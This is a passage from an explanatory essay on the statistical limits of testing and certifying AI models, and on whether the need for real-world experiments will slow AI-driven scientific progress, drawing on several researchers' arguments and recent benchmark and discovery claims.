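| 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | About 3 million |

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles safely, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing the distance without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the car fails less than about three times per million miles.

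These limits don't depend on the model's size or how it works, so testing is practical even for models far too large for exact proofs. But they apply only to the distribution the sample came from. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the miles driven before that change would then be a poor guide.

Even when conditions don't change, a low average error rate can hide a complete failure on a small group. If a disease affects one patient in a million, a sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including anyone who has it. The model could misdiagnose every patient with the disease, and the test would almost certainly not reveal it. The hospital could test the model separately on 3,000 patients with the disease, but only if it can find and identify that many. If the doctors who check the model's answers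 can't tell two diseases apart either, they won't record an error when the model confuses them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a hospital wants lists of diagnoses that include the true one 90% of the time. It takes 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses whom it did not use for training, and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The hospital sorts the scores and uses the 90th smallest as a threshold. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

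The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the true diagnosis on the list. This holds for any model, though a poor one produces longer lists.

The 90% is an average over patients. If 90% of patients have common diseases and the list is always right for them, it can be wrong for all of the remaining 10% and the guarantee still holds. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every record and still keep the lists informative. When records are so detailed that no two are the same, the hospital has no other patients with the same record to learn from.

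A hospital can get a guarantee for each disease by calculating a separate threshold for each one. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine confirmed cases of the disease. The hospital's records contain three cases of the rare disease, so the method can meet the guarantee only by putting that disease on every patient's list. More data of the same kind would fix this, so it is a gap of coverage. If two diseases look identical, the best possible list contains both.

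### Can a model's concepts be identified automatically?

Another approach, called automated ontology identification, aims to find a human concept inside a model and have the model apply it to cases that people cannot judge. For example, people might be able to tell whether a diamond is in a vault in simple situations, but not when a complicated machine has rearranged everything. A method would use the simple cases to find the part of the model's computation that represents "the diamond is in the vault", then use that part to get the answer in the complicated cases.

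Some AI safety researchers suspect that no method can do this with a strong guarantee, but they haven't proved it. Their argument starts by requiring that the method never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people can't label.

If a method meets both requirements, its new "yes" is certain to be right, so people can add that case to the labelled set and run the method again. Each round adds at least one case. If people can always find a model that computes something useful for the next round, the process can stop only when it has covered every case. A small set of easy examples would then determine the answer in every situation.

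The researchers find this implausible because how a concept extends to new cases often depends on what people care about. A diamond's owner would hardly mind if a machine replaced it with its exact mirror image, but a mirror-image dog would look healthy and yet starve, because it could not digest ordinary food. Easy examples of healthy dogs contain no information about mirror images, so it is unclear how a method could learn from them that this change matters.

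Critics object that a procedure can keep adding cases forever without covering all of them. For example, a text classifier could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of a document. It would keep improving but never learn anything about documents with new content. Critics also object that the argument assumes a useful model exists for the harder cases, when one may not exist. Their third objection is that repeating the procedure can't create information. If the easy examples and the method's built-in assumptions determine the answer, a good method could find it in one step, and if they don't, no number of rounds will help.

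The demand for certainty is also unrealistic. If each new label had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every label was right after 100 rounds would be only 37%. A method could decline to answer when a concept becomes ambiguous, so that people choose only plans whose results are clear. But recognising that a concept has become ambiguous may itself require knowing what people value, as with the dog.

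One critic suggested a simpler argument, the same one that limits detectors. If two worlds agree on all the easy examples but differ on a hard case, no method can safely answer "yes" in that case. Taken literally, this would also rule out ordinary learning, because any set of labelled pictures of cats and dogs is compatible with some strange rule for the next picture. Learning works in practice because simple rules usually turn out to be right. That is enough for a good success rate, but a guarantee requires a reason to believe that the simple rule holds in the new case.

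### Certifying what a model would do under intervention

A guarantee about new cases is possible if the right explanation is on a known list. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method that starts with all the candidate causal models that fit the same observations. It finds an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, carries it out on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention.

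If the true model was on the list at the start, it is still there at the end, because no result can contradict it. The remaining candidates agree with each other, and therefore with the true model, on every permitted intervention, including those nobody carried out.

The two coins from the discussion of passive data show how this works. Suppose both coins show heads, and a researcher who only wants to know what changing X would do can repeat that occasion while changing nothing else. If turning X to tails also turns Y to tails, X sets Y. If Y stays heads, either Y sets X or a hidden cause sets both. Both explanations predict that changing X has no effect on Y, so the method can certify that answer and stop without finding out which explanation is true.

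Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. Each image showed three handwritten digits, and the first determined which of the other two the classifier had to label as large or small. In the observed images, large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers changed a single digit's shape or colour, the networks' labels differed from those implied by the digits' shapes 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour.

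More images of the same kind did not help. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random colour, the data contained cases that separated the two rules, and the error on edited images fell to 3% as the training set grew.

The researchers then audited 18 networks designed to have one internal unit for each digit, using 10 images per network. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network would respond to all permitted edits up to a set size. Random edits with the same stopping rule required more than eight times as much change to the images. When the true explanation was among the candidates, every certificate was correct to within 0.05 in the network's output probability.

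The certificates are less reliable when the list of candidates is wrong. In three of the networks, the first digit's internal unit had no effect on which of the other digits the network selected. Every candidate included such an effect, so testing for it would not have helped the method choose between them. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit directly, 97% of the runs with the largest limit ended in a false certificate, with no warning.

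Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the false certificates. As in ordinary testing, rarer errors take more checks to find. If a certificate is wrong for 10% of the permitted interventions, about 30 random checks have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it is wrong for 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

Computation could also limit the method. Finding the intervention that separates two candidates with the fewest resources is NP-complete, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. The audited networks were unusually easy to inspect. Most large models spread a concept over many units, so an auditor would first have to find it. The method is also practical only where interventions are easy to make and harmless, as edits to an image are.

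## How should these limits change forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasts of AI progress should depend on how quickly people or machines can obtain the missing information in each field. Scores on difficult tests in mathematics and interactive games have recently risen from almost zero to very high, but in both areas a system can check many of its ideas quickly and cheaply. In biology, medicine and policy, a single experiment can take weeks or years. People disagree about how much this matters, because a more intelligent system might need fewer experiments or find faster ones.

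### Can intelligence replace data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, expect intelligence to replace much of the data. In an online supplement to the book, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results, but argue that thinking can shorten the wait. A better reasoner might notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a faster test, or run many crude tests at once and untangle the results. If ten explanations remain, it might build a device that works whichever one is true.

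The supplement's main example is general relativity. The theory explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so a good reasoner could have accepted it before astronomers confirmed one of its new predictions during an eclipse in 1919. The example still depends on measurement, because astronomers had to track Mercury before anyone could explain its orbit.

Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar case with a thought experiment in which the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. Over about a month and a half, they transmit a single image from another universe. A civilisation of very clever people studies it for ten years before the next one arrives, and after a few images they have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the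 third frame.

Considering a hypothesis is easier than confirming it. Critics point out that Newton's law of gravity takes far fewer symbols to write than Einstein's equations, so a learner that prefers simple explanations would have no reason to favour Einstein's theory after watching an apple fall. Yudkowsky accepts that Newton's theory might rank higher at that point. In his story, two theories survive ten years of study before the second image rules one out.

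Better reasoning could reduce the number of observations a learner needs. Suppose there are a billion possible explanations and each observation answers one yes-or-no question. A learner whose questions always rule out half of the remaining explanations needs 30 observations, because 2^30 is just over a billion. A learner who rules out only a quarter each time needs 73. Better questions cut the number by more than half, but no learner can guarantee success with fewer than 30. Since an ordinary image contains millions of bits, the minimum number of observations may be very low in practice, and human scientists probably use far more data than they strictly need.

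However, more thought can't answer questions that the data leave open, such as which of the two coins sets the other. So the dispute is largely about what information existing data contain.

### What can't intelligence speed up?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the effect of superhuman AI would fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. As an example of the lack of data, particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

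Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Much of that delay came from a missing idea, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. In a forum discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter finds Amodei too cautious and asks how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

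Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google DeepMind, give more weight to contact with the world. *From AGI to ASI* describes an "embodied bottleneck". An AI system might propose new biological mechanisms at digital speed, but the experiments to confirm them can go only as fast as the chemical reactions or organisms involved. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. But they don't know whether such bottlenecks would stop progress or only slow it, and they find it hard to believe that millions of artificial researchers would make no real difference.

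Building on that work, Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that more computing power helps a system use verified information about the world but doesn't supply any. Their example is an agent that buys goods in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If the environment responds correctly at each step independently with probability δ, the agent succeeds with probability δ^6, which is 53% for δ = 0.9 and 26% for δ = 0.8.

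The formula assumes the agent never retries a step. If the agent could detect each failure and retry once, with the same chance of success, the 53% would rise to 94%. Ding and Wang recommend commercial supply platforms as a source of verified information. They say their argument doesn't favour any particular platform, but both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, so independent tests would be valuable.

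Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks the relevant data don't exist. The internet contains plenty of advice on negotiating or running a company, but few records of each step and its result. Without such records, even learning a hundred times more from each example wouldn't help. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because information about what customers want arises only when real customers make choices. He therefore expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to get better mainly at their own tests.

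One objection is that a system could learn quickly after leaving the data centre. Lampinen and colleagues' agents, for instance, learned a general way of experimenting and applied it to new causal systems. Reed answers that developers can't tell which learning method is best without testing the candidates on a varied set of real problems. This is a reason to expect delays, but it doesn't show how many real problems a good method would need.

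The computer scientist Yann LeCun also treats interventions as central to science. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares scientists to babies of about eight months, who throw toys from a high chair to check that everything falls. But he doesn't think every science needs experiments. Astronomers can't move the planets, yet predicting their paths became much easier once people represented Earth as one of several planets orbiting the Sun. LeCun thinks AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, including better ways to learn such representations. He expects it to remain a tool for scientists for a long time.

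### Progress where experiments are cheap

The cost of testing an idea varies enormously between fields.

| Field | A typical test | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A computer checks a proof | Seconds to hours |
| Software | A computer runs a program | Seconds to hours |
| Interactive games | A player makes a move | Seconds |
| Cell biology | Researchers grow and treat cells | Days to weeks |
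| Animal research | Researchers treat animals and follow them | Months or more |
| Medicine | Doctors run a trial on patients | Years, sometimes decades |
| Economic policy | A government changes a rule | Often years |

Mathematics is the most favourable case because the statement of a well-posed problem determines its answer, so no sensor or experiment is missing and the irreducible loss is zero. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

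These scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems instead of the original 50, after a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise, because even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, the early score would have been only about 9% of the solvable ones.

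The result is impressive, but both sides of the dispute expect rapid progress in mathematics. It also doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The researcher Beren Millidge points out that a model trained on ordinary web pages learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns advanced mathematics, so developers can make large gains by choosing data closer to the task.

Software also offers quick feedback. Genewein and colleagues cite a 500,000-line program that AI systems translated into another programming language in under two weeks. But running a program doesn't reveal everything that matters about it. According to Reed, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of repairing programs.

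In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in a setup that the foundation considers comparable (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra scored 99.9% when it was connected to the games by different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A larger model can't explain the increase from 62.7% to 99.9%, because the model was the same.

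Developers may have trained their models on similar games, so the rise doesn't refute Reed's claim that models become good at what they practise. It does show that a system can close gaps quickly when it can run its own experiments with almost no time or expense. It is much weaker evidence about fields where each attempt takes months.

### An enzyme system in existing DNA data

A biological finding in September 2026 illustrates how far AI can get with data already collected. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude models discovered the system with only high-level direction from scientists.

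About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short, repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The row was beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a protein of unknown function. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named it ART.

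The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic credits Claude with apparently being the first to recognise key features of the wider system. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system. Human scientists carried out all of Anthropic's laboratory experiments, and when the company announced the finding, nobody yet knew what ART does.

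Days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work (The Irish Times: *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He says that his team has studied the system for four years and has regularly used Anthropic's models for three (Cumhuriyet: *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*). The team has not published its findings. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists had no access to records of those inputs.

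The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. If Claude worked independently, the case supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that existing data contain discoveries people have missed. If Claude drew on the Copenhagen team's findings, the 21-hour search benefited from years of human research. Either way, the agents relied on DNA that people had already sequenced, and finding out what ART does still takes experiments.

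The search also shows how a bottleneck can move. Hindustan Times reports that an expert would have needed weeks or months for the same work. Suppose it would have taken six weeks, or 1,008 hours, which makes the agents 48 times as fast. Suppose also that a laboratory needs a month to test each of the 20 leads and can test two at a time. Testing then takes ten months, so the faster search shortens the project only from about 11.4 months to 10. Better judgement would help more, because testing would take only two months if the agents could narrow the 20 leads to the best four without losing the important one.

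### How much faster could a whole project run?

Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on experiments, and let s be the factor by which everything else speeds up. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If experiments take 30% of a project's time and the rest runs ten times faster, the project runs 1/(0.3 + 0.07) = 2.7 times faster. Even if the rest took no time, the project would run only 1/0.3 = 3.3 times faster.

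Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in their supplement with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, making it only 2.5 times faster overall. But they expect an intelligent system to notice the bottleneck and work on it. After the tenfold speed-up in the first example, experiments take 81% of the remaining time, so there is a strong incentive to shorten them.

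The table shows what this could achieve in a hypothetical ten-month project that consists of three one-month experiments, run in sequence, and seven months of other work. In every case, the other work runs ten times faster.

| Change to the experiments | Time spent on experiments | Overall speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Existing data make one experiment unnecessary | 2 months | 3.7 | 5 |
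| An automated laboratory halves the time for each | 1.5 months | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| A simulation replaces two of them | 1 month | 5.9 | 10 |
| All three run at the same time | 1 month | 5.9 | 10 |
| All three run at the same time in an automated laboratory | 0.5 months | 8.3 | 20 |

Existing data can replace an experiment only if they contain the answer, and simulation needs a good description of the mechanism. LeCun describes how researchers can simulate a small cube of the universe in detail, train a neural network to predict what happens inside such a cube, and then use the network to simulate a much larger volume. But Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to avoid real experiments.

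Researchers can run experiments in parallel if they can plan them in advance. In Emadi's example, no plan could guarantee an answer with fewer than ten settings, but a researcher with ten copies of the system could try all ten at once. Experiments can't run in parallel when the result of one determines the next. Amodei expects many experiments to remain sequential for this reason, although he thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on each other, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.

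An automated laboratory removes delays between steps and can work through the night, but cells still take time to grow. If growth takes half of each experiment, even instantaneous robots could only halve the total time. There is little evidence so far of a general AI model running such a laboratory by itself. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate equipment, with appropriate safeguards.

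The Human Genome Project is an encouraging example of people removing a bottleneck. The supplement reports that the project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, the pace in those two years was at least 5.5 times the average of the previous eleven. The gain came from better ways of collecting data, which took time to develop.

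Medicine leaves less room for this. If clinical trials take 80% of the time needed to develop a drug, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1.25 times as fast. An early blood test might shorten the wait for results if it reliably predicts survival, but researchers first need patients' long-term outcomes to show that it does.

The formula measures how quickly one project finishes, not how many projects can run at once. With enough laboratories and patients, a million artificial researchers could work on many diseases in parallel and greatly increase the number of discoveries per year, even if each discovery took nearly as long as before.

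AI research falls between software and laboratory science, because its experiments run on computers but can be expensive. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* estimates that better software, broadly defined to include better data, has produced about half of AI progress in the last five years, and suggests that full automation might speed up this half tenfold. If the contribution from computing power stayed the same and the two simply added up, total progress would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. Costly experiments could reduce that figure, but the presentation doesn't consider this or any other single bottleneck decisive.

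### What should forecasters watch?

Higher scores in mathematics will not resolve the dispute, because both sides expect them. The observations in the table would be more informative.

| Observation | Evidence that intelligence can replace much of the data | Evidence that experiments set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text from before a discovery | It proposes the discovery and ranks it highly | It rarely does so |
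| Number of experiments per confirmed discovery | Falls sharply | Stays about the same |
| Predictions for untested gene pairs | Improve without new perturbation data | Improve mainly with new perturbation data |
| Equal training in simulations and real environments | Similar results | Clearly better results in real environments |
| Skill in a field such as negotiation | Appears before wide use in that field | Appears mainly after wide use |

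CRISPR would make a good test of the first kind. Researchers could train a model only on text from before anyone had used CRISPR to edit genes, then ask it which natural systems might become useful tools. A single success would prove little, because the people who chose the question would know the answer. A fair test would include many systems that never became useful tools and check how highly the model ranked the few that did.

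Ding and Wang propose a comparison of the fourth kind. They predict that real environments with reliable checks will be better sources of training data than simulations or a model's own output. They expect systems trained in such environments to learn from fewer examples, avoid deterioration for longer and discover new concepts faster. They say they will retract their position if certain experiments fail to show an advantage.

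ART offers a smaller test. If AI agents correctly predict its function and laboratories need only a few experiments to confirm it, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If finding its function takes a long series of experiments, each prompted by an unexpected result, that would support those who expect real-world experiments to limit the pace of progress.

Forecasters could also record how much of a project's time is spent waiting for results. Suppose waiting used to take 30% of the time in a field. If projects there become two or three times faster and waiting takes up most of the remaining time, AI has sped up the thinking but not the experiments. If projects become more than 3.3 times faster, someone must have found a way to shorten, combine or avoid experiments.
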